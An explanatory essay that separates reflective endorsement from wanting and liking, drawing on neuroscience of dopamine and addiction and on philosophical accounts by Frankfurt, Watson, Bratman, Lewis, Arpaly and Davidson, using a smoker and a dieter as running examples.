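# Reflective endorsement as a signal distinct from wanting and liking

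## What wanting, liking and endorsing are

Wanting, liking and reflective endorsement are three ways a person can relate to the same thing. Neuroscientists use "wanting" to mean the pull that a thing, or a cue for it, exerts on attention and action, which they also call incentive salience. Liking is the pleasure of getting the thing. Reflective endorsement is standing behind a desire or an action, or being disposed to do so after thinking it over.

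A smoker can want a cigarette without much liking it or endorsing her desire for it. She might leave a long meeting, see a colleague's lighter and crave a cigarette. She might then barely enjoy smoking it and wish the whole time that the craving would go away for good. Such cases are common. Anselme and Robinson (2015), in *"Wanting," "Liking," and Their Relation to Consciousness*, describe nicotine as a drug that people want intensely even though it gives them little or no euphoria, and observe that knowing about lung cancer is usually not enough to make a smoker stop. *"Wanting" versus "needing" related value*, a meta-analysis of brain-imaging studies, cites experiments in which pictures of cigarettes led smokers to smoke more even after they had smoked their fill.

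Experiments since the late 1980s have separated wanting from liking in the brain. It is far less clear whether the smoker's wish to be rid of her craving has a similarly distinct basis there. The methods used to separate wanting from liking give an idea of what evidence would be needed to find out.

### Separating wanting from liking

In the 1980s most neuroscientists believed that dopamine, a chemical messenger between neurons, produced pleasure. Their best evidence came from Roy Wise, who had found that animals on dopamine-blocking drugs gradually stopped working for food, as though they no longer enjoyed it. Berridge (2018) recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that he too was mostly convinced until he began to measure pleasure directly.

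He measured liking by facial expression. Human infants, apes, monkeys and rats all lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one. Rats on a dopamine-blocking drug licked their lips at sugar just as much as they did without it, though they should have done so less if dopamine produced pleasure. The Michigan group then used a neurotoxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine projections to the nucleus accumbens and dorsal striatum, structures deep in the forebrain that handle motivation and movement. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, report that rats with 98–99% of the dopamine gone never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but still showed normal facial signs of liking when an experimenter infused a sweet solution into their mouths.

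The lesioned rats' facial reactions still followed how good the taste was to them, which counts against the idea that the reactions had become a reflex unrelated to pleasure. After experimenters trained the rats to associate the sweet taste with nausea, the rats gaped at it in disgust. A drug that makes food more palatable without acting on dopamine also increased their liking reactions.

Raising dopamine increases wanting but does not change liking. Anselme and Robinson describe mutant mice whose dopamine levels outside the cells were 170% above normal. These mice pursued sugar more eagerly than ordinary mice but showed no more pleasure on tasting it. Electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, which also activates the dopamine system, made rats eat more while their faces showed more aversion. Berridge and his colleagues traced liking to a handful of "hedonic hotspots", each about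 a cubic millimetre in a rat, where opioid and related chemicals can double or triple the liking reactions but dopamine never increases them.

The limited results in people agree. When experimenters lower dopamine, volunteers say they want less of a food or drug but rate it as just as pleasant as before. Parkinson's patients, whose disease depletes dopamine, give normal pleasantness ratings to sugar and milkshakes.

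Another possible explanation for the effects of extra dopamine is that the animal works harder because it expects the sugar to be nicer. Cindy Wyvell and Berridge published an experiment in 2000 that bears on this. The philosopher Richard Holton and Berridge describe it in detail in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice* (2013). On some days rats learned to press a lever for sugar, and on other days they learned that a certain sound meant sugar would come without a lever press. Wyvell then injected amphetamine, which releases dopamine, into the brains of one group and an inert substance into the brains of the other. No sugar came during the test, whatever the rats did, so they could not learn anything new from tasting it.

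While the room was quiet, the two groups pressed the lever equally often. When the sound came on, both pressed more. The amphetamine rats pressed over four times as often as they had before, and more than 50% more than the controls. When the sound stopped, the extra pressing stopped too, although the drug was still in the brain. In separate tests of their facial reactions, both groups liked sugar to the same degree.

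If amphetamine had made the rats expect sugar to be better, they should also have pressed the lever more when no sound was playing. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* presents the same pattern and adds a control sound that had never been paired with sugar, which did not increase pressing either. A critic could still say that the sugar sound briefly raised the rats' expectations, since the experimenters inferred expectation only from lever pressing. Holton and Berridge reply that nothing in the design would make the sound do this.

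A later experiment is a better reply to the critic. Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats that when a lever appeared, water as salty as the Dead Sea would be squirted into their mouths, and the rats learned to shrink from the lever. The experimenters then injected the rats with drugs that mimic severe salt deficiency, a state these animals had never been in. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and nibbled it, though they had not yet tasted salt in their new condition. They had only unpleasant memories of the lever, so an expectation of pleasure based on experience cannot explain why they wanted it.

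The most influential alternative to this interpretation treats bursts of dopamine as a learning signal that marks a reward as better than predicted. On that account, the smoker's brain has learned to overrate cigarettes. Holton and Berridge answer that the studies behind this view varied what the animals had learned but held their bodily state fixed, so wanting and learning rose and fell together and could not be distinguished. The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls raises a different objection in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025). He calls the dissociation between wanting and liking only "apparent", and argues that evolution would use one specification of a reward both to make an animal work for it and to produce the emotion on getting it, because this is efficient. That is a good reason to expect wanting and liking to go together most of the time,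 which Berridge accepts, but it is less helpful in explaining why some rats starve beside food they would enjoy.

### Why addiction widens the gap

Terry Robinson and Berridge used this dissociation in their 1993 incentive-sensitization theory of addiction. Repeated, intermittent doses of an addictive drug make a vulnerable person's dopamine system over-reactive to the drug and its cues. This over-reactivity, or sensitization, can last for years after the last dose. Because dopamine drives wanting but not liking, the person comes to want the drug more and more without enjoying it more.

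The surges come with cues, such as the lighter seen by the smoker outside her meeting. Robinson and Berridge note that flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving for most of a long flight and begin to crave towards the end, when they will soon be able to smoke.

The theory does not require her enjoyment to have faded. Robinson and Berridge say there is little evidence that liking usually declines in addiction, and that a figure in their 1993 paper gave the contrary impression. In one ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time while their liking for it stayed high, so the gap between the two grew. The extreme case, wanting something without liking it at all, is best documented in rats. When experimenters stimulated a rat's amygdala each time it met an electrified rod, the rat kept returning to touch the rod and climbed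 a barrier to reach it, although the shocks still hurt. Robinson and Berridge claim only that this may be possible in a few extreme cases of human addiction. The smoker, who gets a little pleasure and a great deal of craving, is a milder and much better supported example of wanting more than one likes.

Robinson and Berridge's latest review, *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* (2026), responds to critics who pose a serious challenge to the theory by citing two brain-scanning studies in which an opioid dose released no detectable dopamine in people long dependent on heroin. Robinson and Berridge reply that the scans took place 24 hours after the patients' last dose of methadone, when tolerance can mask sensitization. They add that the method is insensitive. It measures how much of a radioactive tracer dopamine displaces, and displacing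 10% takes roughly a fivefold rise in dopamine, so the 8–9% that another group found after morphine may reflect a large release. They also concede that the human evidence is scant and somewhat contradictory. For opioids, the theory therefore relies heavily on animal work and on brain responses to drug cues. Nicotine stimulates the dopamine system and falls outside this dispute.

The 2026 review also describes the theory as being about people who remain liable to relapse "despite a sincere resolution to abstain". The theory explains the urge that defeats this resolution and attributes restraint of the urge to the frontal cortex, but it doesn't explain what the resolution is. The resolution can't be explained as restraint, because people also restrain desires they wholly approve of, such as the desire to laugh at a funeral.

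### Cognitive wanting

Berridge also recognises a second kind of wanting, cognitive wanting, which is directed at a goal. It relies on memories that a person can consciously recall and on expectations about what an action will bring, and it depends less on dopamine than incentive salience does. Anselme and Robinson give the example of someone who wants to watch a film on television and arranges the evening to be home in time. Normally the two kinds of wanting work together, with incentive salience making the plan feel urgent, but they can diverge. People who become short of salt for the first time sometimes feel slightly ill without craving it, because they have no memory of salt as a remedy. The craving starts when they encounter salt or a cue for it.

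Endorsement needs a category of its own, separate from incentive salience and cognitive wanting. A smoker's craving can be described as incentive salience and her wish to quit as cognitive wanting, but she can also cognitively want the cigarette. Suppose she runs out at midnight, remembers a petrol station that stays open until one, and drives there. Each step draws on memory and expected results. Robinson and Berridge stress how inventive people with addictions have to be in finding money and sellers, and they use the point against theories that reduce addiction to habit. She can also want the cigarette itself in this way, not only the means of getting it. She may believe that it will steady her before a difficult phone call, want it for that reason, and still wish she were not someone who smokes before phone calls.

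Cognitive wanting also differs from endorsement because it is directed at outcomes, such as a film or a steadier voice, rather than at a desire or action itself. She could have a cognitive want about her own craving, which philosophers call a second-order desire, but whether having one amounts to endorsing anything is a separate question.

Being aware of a want is also different from endorsing it. In a study by Marian Fischman and Richard Foltin, cocaine users could press one button for a very small dose of cocaine and another for salt water. The users said that neither button gave them anything and that they were sampling both equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. So a person can want something without noticing. The smoker notices her want and disowns it, which shows that a want can be conscious, put into words and part of a plan without being endorsed.

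### Three hypotheses about endorsement

The work on wanting and liking succeeded because each state had its own behavioural sign, lever pressing for wanting and facial reactions for liking, and because experimenters could change one sign without changing the other. Endorsement has no known equivalent to a facial reaction such as lip licking, so the evidence has to come from what people say and do and from measurements of their brains.

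Most of the brain measurements use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a slow, indirect sign of neural activity in patches of tissue a few millimetres across. Two regions behind the forehead matter most here. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) is low and near the midline, and its activity varies with how much an option is worth overall to the person choosing. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC) is higher and to the side, and researchers link it with working memory, control and difficult choices.

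One hypothesis is that endorsement has its own signal, as wanting and liking do. Suppose two smokers have equal cravings and get equal pleasure from smoking, but only one is content to smoke. If the hypothesis is right, some measurement should differ between them, even after controlling for how much each values a cigarette overall. The strongest evidence would be an intervention that changed what the unwilling smoker endorsed without changing her craving or pleasure. Failing to find the signal with fMRI would be weaker evidence, because fMRI pools the activity of many neurons in each patch of tissue and could miss a few specialised ones.

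A second hypothesis is that endorsement is just the ordinary value signal applied to other content. This draws on a common view of how people choose. *Liking versus Wanting*, an unpublished philosophy paper, describes how the brain's evaluative networks respond to imagined options as well as present experiences, and how regions including the vmPFC receive the results in a common currency, so that a person can compare very different things. If so, those networks can evaluate the thought of being free of cigarettes in five years, or the thought "here I am, smoking again", just as they evaluate the thought of a cigarette. Steven Byrnes's model of a brain-like AI works along these lines. The hypothesis predicts that a pattern of vmPFC activity that tracks the smoker's preferences among snacks will also track how she feels about being a smoker, provided she is thinking about it. Once the experimenter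 has accounted for value and for the content of her thoughts, no separate endorsement signal should remain. The value signal should also rise when she thinks of the cigarette and fall when she thinks of herself smoking it.

The remaining possibility is that no standing state exists and deliberation produces a verdict when something prompts it. A scan of the smoker before anyone raised the subject would then contain the materials for a verdict, such as her memories of failed attempts to quit, her craving and her fear of illness, but no verdict. A signal should build up as she deliberates, more slowly when the considerations are evenly balanced, perhaps with the dlPFC engaged. Her verdict might also depend on what she thought of first.

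Consistent answers would not refute this hypothesis. Someone who has never multiplied 17 by 6 can answer 102 on Monday and again on Thursday without having known the answer beforehand. Repeated questioning also creates a problem, because the smoker may remember her first verdict instead of reaching it again. The first answer is therefore the most informative, and an experimenter can collect only one per person.

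Some of the hypotheses could be true together. The brain might construct a verdict when asked, using only ordinary value signals, and a distinctive signal, if there is one, might appear only during deliberation. Experiments therefore need to test separately whether any signal distinguishes endorsement from value and whether that signal is present before the smoker is asked.

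## Choosing a definition of endorsement

Anyone who looks for endorsement in the brain must first decide what would count as finding it. Philosophers have offered several definitions, and they conflict even in ordinary cases. For example, they differ on whether the following version of the smoker from the last section endorses smoking. She craves cigarettes and wishes she didn't. She is also nursing her father through a long illness, and when she thinks it over, she concludes that smoking is worth it on balance, because it steadies her and she can't face quitting while he needs her. She has never settled how much her craving should count when she plans her day, and she sometimes allows for it and sometimes ignores it.

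### Desires about desires

Most of the modern discussion starts from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 article *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. A smoker's craving is first-order, and her wish to be rid of it is second-order.

Frankfurt thought that siding with a desire takes more than a second-order desire, which is wanting to have the desire. He imagined a doctor who treats drug addicts and believes he could help them better if he knew what their craving was like. The doctor wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to take it, and he might sensibly make sure he couldn't. Frankfurt therefore defined a narrower state, the second-order volition, which is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. The doctor has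 no such volition in favour of his desire for the drug.

Frankfurt then compared three addicts with the same physiology and the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict wants the drug, also wants to abstain, and wants to act on the desire to abstain. When he takes the drug anyway, he can meaningfully say that "a force other than his own" moved him. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded. He couldn't have abstained, but Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug freely, because he wants to be moved by his craving. The third addict, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, may have conflicting desires and may reason cleverly about how to get the drug, but he has no preference about which desire moves him.

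Frankfurt's definition is an attractive starting point for an experiment because his addicts all crave and take the drug, so some further mental state must distinguish them. For Frankfurt, that state is a second-order volition, which a person can form on a whim, without deliberating or taking a moral view of the matter. Because a second-order volition is a preference, neuroscientists can draw on their experience in looking for preferences.

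The smoker's case is less clear. She may want the craving gone and, while it lasts, want it not to move her to smoke, which would make her like the unwilling addict. Or she may regret having the craving, as someone might regret needing spectacles, but be content to act on it while it lasts. In that case she has a second-order volition in favour of smoking. In both cases she would answer yes on a questionnaire whose only question was whether she wished she didn't want to smoke.

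### The regress objection

The standard objection to Frankfurt is that a second-order volition is just one more desire. Watson (1975) argues in *Free Agency* that when the smoker's craving conflicts with her wish to be rid of it, the wish only adds to the number of competing desires. Being about another desire does not explain why the wish should count as her own position. She might be a wanton about her second-order desires and not care which of them wins. If she needs a third-order desire to back a second-order one, she will need a fourth-order desire to back the third, and so on without end.

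Frankfurt anticipated this problem and wrote that a person can end the series of higher-order desires by identifying "decisively" with a first-order desire, after which no question about higher orders remains. Watson found this arbitrary, since it seems to mean only that she refuses to go any further. He added that if decisive commitment is what matters, she could commit herself directly to a course of action, and the hierarchy of desires would be unnecessary.

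Watson's own proposal starts from Plato's distinction between desiring something and judging it good. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent's face with the racquet. Neither sees any value in doing so. More often, people see some value in what they want but want it out of proportion to that value. Two men who abstain from sex illustrate the difference. One has decided that celibacy is the more fulfilling life but regards giving up sex as a loss, while the other thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and doesn't believe he is losing anything.

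Watson distinguishes a person's valuational system, the considerations from which she judges what to do, all things considered, from her motivational system, the considerations that move her to act. The two must overlap a good deal, because a supposed value that never inclined her to act would not really be one of her values. But they can diverge, and then she may do what she judges not worth doing. If she does it freely, this is akrasia, or weakness of will.

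Watson thinks the regress doesn't extend to judgements. A person can ask whether she stands behind any given value, but she can reject it only on the basis of her other values. If she rejected them all at once, she would have no point of view left from which to reject anything. He also thinks Frankfurt gets the order of explanation wrong. People deciding what to do usually start by asking which action is most worth doing, not which of their desires should win. Once someone judges that an action is best, her reasons for doing it are also reasons to want her desire to do it to win, so the second-order volition comes from the judgement.

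On this definition the smoker endorses smoking, at least for now. Her wish to be free of the craving might even be the desire that is alien to her. Watson describes people who grew up believing that divorce is always wrong and still recoil from it, although they see no reason to stay married. They may express the aversion in moral language and feel guilty when they go against it, but he doesn't count it among their values. If the smoker's wish is left over from anti-smoking lessons at school that no longer persuade her, he would have to exclude it from her values too.

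*Free Agency* is most vulnerable to cases where people commit fully to something they don't judge best. A surgeon might conclude on calm reflection that he ought to stay in medicine, but leave to play in a mediocre jazz band and feel no regret or inner division. It would be odd to say that he doesn't stand behind his new life. Watson came to accept this kind of objection, and in 1987 he described his earlier view as too rationalistic.

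Watson's account is also hard to apply in practice. It identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that she would articulate in a "cool and non-self-deceptive moment". He notes that some desires influence judgement while they last. In the middle of a craving, the smoker may sincerely say that this cigarette is worth having, though she would deny it an hour earlier or later. An experimenter would need an independent way to tell which of her judgements came from a cool moment.

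Still, there is another reason to prefer judgements to desires. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) points out that people also regard beliefs, emotions and moods as their own or as alien, and that it is hard to extend Frankfurt's account to these. The obvious extension, that a belief is someone's own if she desires to have it, fails because a patient may badly want to believe that a lump is harmless without this making the belief any more her own. *Desires and Beliefs* instead gives a crucial role to a higher-order belief.

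### Frankfurt's later replies

Frankfurt accepted part of the criticism. Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt, in *Identification and Wholeheartedness*, conceded that his notion of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure". He explained it by comparison with checking a sum. Someone could go over her arithmetic forever, but she has a good reason to stop once she is confident of getting the same answer again. Similarly, a person commits herself wholeheartedly when she believes that further reflection would not change her mind, and this belief gives her a non-arbitrary reason to stop.

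But the commitment is still something she does, and she might have reservations about it. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt therefore turned to a state he called satisfaction. A person identifies with a desire if she has a higher-order desire in its favour and is satisfied with that higher-order desire, meaning that she has no tendency to change it. Satisfaction is the absence of restlessness about the higher-order desire, so it adds no new attitude for her to endorse and the regress doesn't start.

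A depressed or exhausted smoker might also lack this restlessness, because she has no energy to revise anything. Frankfurt tried to exclude her by requiring that the lack of restlessness come from the person's understanding of her own condition. This helps, but the account now seems to use her understanding to explain much of what satisfaction was supposed to explain. Peeters grants that both of Frankfurt's later attempts solve the regress problem, but argues that they don't give sufficient grounds for personhood.

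Satisfaction would also be hard to measure, because it is an absence across a person's whole mind and so has no location. A wanton isn't restless about his second-order desires either, so an experimenter would have to show both that the person had the higher-order desire and that nothing inclined them to change it. The smoker would probably fail this test for both her conclusion that smoking is worth it and her wish to be rid of the craving. The conclusion somewhat inclines her to give up the wish, and the wish somewhat inclines her to reconsider the conclusion. On Frankfurt's later view she is ambivalent, and endorses neither smoking nor giving it up.

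Other philosophers have answered the regress objection by looking at a person's past. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes philosophers such as Frankfurt and Michael Bratman, who look for the right structure among a person's attitudes, from others such as Gerald Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele, whose procedural approach considers how the attitudes came about. Suppose a hypnotist implanted the smoker's wish to quit. On a procedural view, this could count against the wish being her own even if it fitted with everything else she wants. A brain scan alone could not show whether the wish was her own on this view, because two people could be in the same state today after arriving at it in different ways.

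### Policies about what to count as a reason

Bratman's answer to the regress relies on intentions instead of desires. A person can have conflicting desires without being irrational, but it is irrational for her to intend two things she knows she can't do together. Intentions also tend to persist, and people build other plans around them. A policy is a general intention, such as the intention to go running every Sunday. According to a review of Bratman's collection *Structures of Agency*, the policies that matter for self-government are those about how to weigh considerations in deliberation. For example, a manager with a bad temper might have a policy of giving no weight to her desire for revenge when she decides how to treat her staff.

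Bratman argues that a policy has a better claim than a desire to represent where someone stands because policies help a person remain the same person over time. Philosophers in the tradition of John Locke hold that someone remains the same person through connections among her mental states, such as remembering last year or carrying out an intention formed last week. The manager creates such connections when she applies the same policy on Monday and Thursday and expects to apply it next month, but a passing wish about her temper would not create them.

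Policies can also settle questions that value judgements leave open. Someone may judge that her work and her family are both worth a great deal but find no argument that determines how to divide her time between them. She has to commit to some way of weighing them, and that commitment reveals something about her that her value judgements did not.

On Bratman's view, the smoker has not yet taken a position on her craving because she has no policy about it, so an experimenter would have nothing to detect. This is plausible for someone who hasn't made up her mind, but less plausible for a smoker who feels constant, vivid disgust at her craving and has never formed a policy about it.

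The opposite problem is a stable intention that its owner rejects. Hinchman (2017) argues in *What on Earth Was I Thinking* that such intentions are possible, and gives the example of an unwilling addict who plans ahead. Our smoker could easily become one. She might buy enough cigarettes every Friday to last the weekend, arrange her shopping around this, and hate the routine.

Bratman can reply that a plan to buy cigarettes is not a policy about what to count as a reason. But a smoker could have such a policy too. She might always leave a gap between meetings because she knows that she can't concentrate while craving. She then gives the craving weight in her deliberations, as someone with a bad knee takes account of stairs. Watson notes that an unsatisfied desire can give a person a reason to get rid of it, by satisfying it or taking a cold shower, without giving her any reason to think its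 object worth having. So Bratman would have to say that she endorses smoking only if her policy is to treat the craving as a sign that smoking is worthwhile, which brings him close to defining endorsement by judgement.

### What she would want under ideal conditions

The smoker may be badly informed. She may wish her craving away because she imagines former smokers are serene, and has never pictured a bad night at her father's bedside without a cigarette. Or she may judge smoking worthwhile because she has never vividly imagined having emphysema. An obvious remedy is to ask what she would want if she knew and imagined more.

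Lewis proposed a definition of this kind in *Dispositional theories of value* (1999, first read in 1989). On his account, something is a value if we are disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He took valuing something to be desiring to desire it, and ideal conditions to be the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. Lewis was defining value for a "we" that he also had to specify, but his definition is easy to adapt to one person's endorsement. The smoker endorses smoking if she would want to want it after imagining, as fully as possible, life with and without it.

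The idea is older than Lewis. In *Desiring to Desire*, Pigden traces it to a paper Bertrand Russell read to a secret Cambridge society in 1897. G. E. Moore attacked the same definition in *Principia Ethica*. He argued that someone can know that she desires to desire a thing and still sensibly wonder whether it is good. If the definition gave the meaning of "good", the answer would be obvious to anyone who understood the words. Moore's argument lost much of its force once philosophers accepted that two expressions can differ in meaning and still stand for the same property, as "water" and "H₂O" do. They also came to doubt that a correct definition must be obvious to every competent speaker. Pigden thinks a modified version of the argument still defeats Lewis.

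An experimenter doesn't need to settle this dispute, because she wants to know what the smoker endorses, not whether it is good. But she faces a similar question about endorsement. Suppose the smoker learned that after perfect imagining she would want to want cigarettes, and was appalled. It isn't obvious that this hypothetical desire, rather than her actual horror, should determine what she endorses.

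She will also have to decide which conditions are ideal. Murphy (1999) compares philosophers who define well-being by what people would desire in some hypothetical situation. Henry Sidgwick and Peter Railton require perfect or full information, while Richard Brandt requires only knowledge of established facts. Experiments based on these different conditions could give different results for the same smoker. Lewis was uneasy that his theory came "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed. This dependence on dispositions is harmless in an account of what one person endorses, since we expect people with different dispositions to endorse different things.

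### Huckleberry Finn

All of these definitions treat some reflective attitude as showing where a person really stands. Nomy Arpaly uses Mark Twain's *Huckleberry Finn* to argue that such an attitude may not show this. Huck is travelling with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck believes, as the adults around him have taught him, that helping Jim amounts to stealing from Jim's owner. He resolves to turn Jim in and paddles off to do it, but when two men looking for runaways question him, he finds that he can't. He lies to protect Jim and then reproaches himself for his weakness.

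Arpaly thinks Huck lies for a good reason and deserves credit for it. In her view, he has come to see Jim as a person like himself during their time on the raft, and this moves him to lie, although he has no principles that would allow him to say so. She disagrees that Huck's judgement shows where he stands, which would make the lie a stray impulse that got the better of him. She claims more generally that a desire can belong fully to someone who rejects it on reflection.

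There is some evidence that other people see such cases the same way. The Experimental Philosophy Blog reports that when an agent rejects a desire to do something good, people tend to regard that desire as part of her true self. But it also suggests that this is because people tend to see whatever is good about anything, not just agents, as its essence. For example, they will say that the real essence of a rambling academic paper is the one valuable idea in it. If that is right, our intuitions about Huck may mostly reflect our opinion of slavery, and a slaveholder would presumably find Huck's true self in his conscience instead.

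Scanlon allows for Arpaly's conclusion without relying on intuitions about a true self. He argues that a desire might be truly part of us because of its role in our lives or its relation to our other desires, whether or not we freely adopted it. Huck's concern for Jim could meet this condition, but so could a craving that has shaped someone's daily life for thirty years.

One reply to Arpaly is that Huck has not really reflected. He repeats what he has learned, much like the people who still recoil from divorce. If he fully imagined Jim's return to slavery, he would probably want to protect Jim. I think this is true of Huck in the novel, but Arpaly's argument only requires that someone could really reflect and still believe he should turn Jim in.

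A more stubborn Huck would go on thinking it wrong to help Jim no matter how long he reflected, but could still help him because of the same concern.

A better reply is that a person can endorse something without that endorsement being authoritative. Arpaly assumes that Huck has reached a verdict, since otherwise he could not have acted against it. That is a psychological claim, and it leaves open the ethical question of whether his verdict should settle who he is or how much credit he deserves. So an experimenter can look for endorsement without supposing that it reveals a true self. But when a person disowns a desire, the experimenter can't conclude that the desire has nothing to do with what the person cares about.

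### What each definition asks an experimenter to measure

The table sets out what each definition implies about the smoker and what evidence it would take to apply it.

| Definition | She endorses smoking if | Verdict on the smoker | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order volition | she wants her craving to be what moves her | No if she wants it not to move her; yes if she only regrets having it | A present state: her preference about which desire prevails |
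| Satisfaction | she has such a volition and no tendency to change it | Ambivalent, so no endorsement either way | A present state, and the absence of pressure to revise it |
| Considered judgement | she judges smoking worth it in a cool and honest moment | Yes | A judgement, with a check on the conditions in which she made it |
| Self-governing policy | she has a policy of treating the craving as a reason to smoke | No position yet | A standing policy, visible in how she weighs the craving over weeks |
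| Desire to desire under ideal conditions | she would want to want it after imagining it fully | Unknown until someone specifies and tests the conditions | A disposition: what she would want in those conditions |

These differences would affect the results of an experiment. Suppose one laboratory trains a program to predict from brain scans whether people wish they didn't have a desire, and another trains a program to predict whether they judge acting on it worthwhile. Both laboratories might say their program detects endorsement. Even if both programs were perfectly accurate, they could classify the smoker differently. If the laboratories pooled their data, they might conclude that endorsement has no consistent signal in the brain, when they had measured two different things.

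The safest course is to record the judgement about the action and the volition about the desire separately, and to ask about a policy only where enough time has passed for one to become apparent. For most people and most desires, the answers will probably agree. Cases where they differ, like the smoker's, are useful because they show which state a signal tracks.

If a single definition is needed, the best choice is what a person would stand behind after thinking it over under stated conditions. Several competing definitions are already partly hypothetical in this way. Frankfurt's wholehearted person believes that further reflection would not change her mind, Watson appeals to what someone would articulate in a cool moment, and Lewis makes the disposition explicit. The drawback is that the experimenter has to specify how long the person reflects, what she knows, and whether she is craving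 a cigarette at the time.

### Dispositions and stored verdicts

A disposition can be real even if nothing represents its outcome in advance. A glass on a shelf is fragile, though nothing in it represents its breaking. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis gives the example of a disc that would cause a sensation of yellow in him if he came across it. The disc's surface and his visual system, neither of which contains the sensation beforehand, would together produce it. Philosophers call features like these the causal basis of a disposition. The person in the last section who had never multiplied 17 by 6 was disposed to answer 102 in the same sense, and the causal basis was her knowledge of arithmetic.

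So it could be true today that the smoker would reject smoking on reflection, although nothing in her brain yet represents that rejection. Her disposition to reject it might rest on her memories, her fear of illness, her love for her father and her habits of reasoning. A scan that found no endorsement signal would not show that she lacked the disposition, and predicting her verdict correctly would not show that she had already stored it. An engineer can predict from the structure of a glass that it will break, and a neuroscientist might likewise predict the smoker's verdict from the considerations that will later produce it. To show that the verdict was stored, the neuroscientist would need evidence that the smoker's brain already represented it and that she retrieved it instead of working it out. A policy is the most likely candidate for storage, since someone who has adopted one can remember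 doing so.

Testing a disposition can also change it. On the simplest analysis, a thing has a disposition if it would give the relevant response when tested. This analysis fails in cases that Lewis called finkish. For example, a sorcerer might watch over a fragile glass, ready to harden it the instant anyone struck it. The glass is fragile, but it would not break if struck. Lewis's solution was to ask whether the glass would break if it kept its present structure for long enough after the blow.

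Similarly, the smoker may be disposed to side with her craving, but a researcher's question may embarrass her so much that she comes to see smoking differently before she has thought about it. Her answer would be sincere but a poor guide to her earlier disposition. Changing her mind because she remembered her father's cough would be different, since weighing such memories is part of reflection. An experimenter could try to tell the two cases apart by measuring her craving and embarrassment before and after the question, and by asking it in more than one way.

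## Telling weakness of will from a change of mind

A dieter resolves on Sunday to eat no cake at a party on Friday, but on Friday she eats a slice. She may have still thought while eating it that she ought to refuse, or she may have decided when she saw the cake that one slice would be fine. Her behaviour would look the same either way, and she might feel the same guilt on Saturday. But what she endorses and what she wants conflict at a single moment only if she still thought she ought to refuse. If she changed her mind, a single state that favoured refusing on Sunday and eating on Friday would explain everything she did.

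### An old puzzle

If the dieter freely ate the cake while still judging that she ought to refuse, her action was akratic (from the Greek for lack of self-control). In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates denies that akrasia happens, claiming that nobody who believes a better course is open to her will carry on with a worse one. Aristotle objected that this plainly conflicts with what we observe, but he partly agreed with Socrates. He compared akratic people to those who are asleep, mad or drunk, who have knowledge but can't use it, and who may recite a proof without understanding it.

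R. M. Hare revived Socrates's position in the 1950s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), Hare held that sincerely judging that you ought to do something includes commanding yourself to do it, and that you can't sincerely accept such a command without obeying it if you can. On his view, either the dieter couldn't stop herself or she didn't really judge that she ought to refuse. Perhaps she meant only that most people would say she ought to.

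Both of Hare's explanations fit some cases of apparent akrasia, but they don't seem to cover all of them. J. L. Austin imagines taking two portions of ice cream at a college dinner when there is only one for each guest. He doesn't snatch at them or lose control, and he remarks that people often give in to temptation "with calm and even with finesse". Anyone who claims to have observed akrasia still has to rule out both of Hare's explanations.

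### Davidson's argument

Donald Davidson was certain that akratic actions occur, and in a 1970 paper he asked why philosophers kept denying it. He blamed two attractive principles about someone who believes she is free to do either of two things:

- If she wants to do one more than the other, then she will do the one she wants more, if she intentionally does either.
- If she judges that one would be better than the other, then she wants to do it more.

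Suppose the dieter judges it better to refuse the cake than to eat it. Since her judgement determines what she wants more, she wants to refuse more than she wants to eat it. Since what she wants more determines what she does, she will refuse if she intentionally does either. So she can't intentionally eat the cake while judging it better to refuse. "Wanting" here covers anything that motivates her, so it is broader than incentive salience.

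Davidson kept both principles and looked more closely at the judgement. Deliberation starts from particular considerations. She judges that eating is better in light of the taste and that refusing is better in light of her diet, but neither judgement settles the matter. She can then judge that refusing is better in light of everything she thinks relevant. Davidson's key claim is that this all-things-considered judgement is still conditional, because it only relates refusing to a body of reasons. She has to take a further step to judge unconditionally that refusing is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares her to a detective who sees that all his evidence points to Colonel Mustard but has not yet concluded that Mustard did it.

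Davidson's two principles apply to unconditional judgements, so the dieter can judge that refusing is better all things considered, fail to judge unconditionally that it is better, and eat. Tenenbaum adds that Davidson thought she in fact judges unconditionally that eating is better. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, she might do this by reasoning from the deliciousness of the cake alone, although she has already judged that her health matters more.

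She is irrational because she breaks what Davidson called the principle of continence, which requires people to do what they judge best on the basis of all the available relevant reasons. But she doesn't contradict herself, because "refusing is better in light of everything I have considered" and "eating is better" are logically compatible.

If Davidson is right, the dieter's conflict is between two judgements, and her unconditional judgement agrees with her desire. Whether her endorsement conflicts with her desire then depends on which judgement counts as endorsement. If endorsement is what she would stand behind after thinking it over, the all-things-considered judgement is the natural choice. But if an interviewer simply asked her whether it was better to eat the cake, she might give her unconditional judgement.

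Many philosophers think Davidson left out the most troubling cases. Michael Bratman described Sam, who is depressed and well into a bottle of wine although he needs a clear head in the morning. When a friend questions him, Sam says he thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. Davidson has to say that Sam has not reached an unconditional judgement, but nothing in the story suggests that Sam is still making up his mind.

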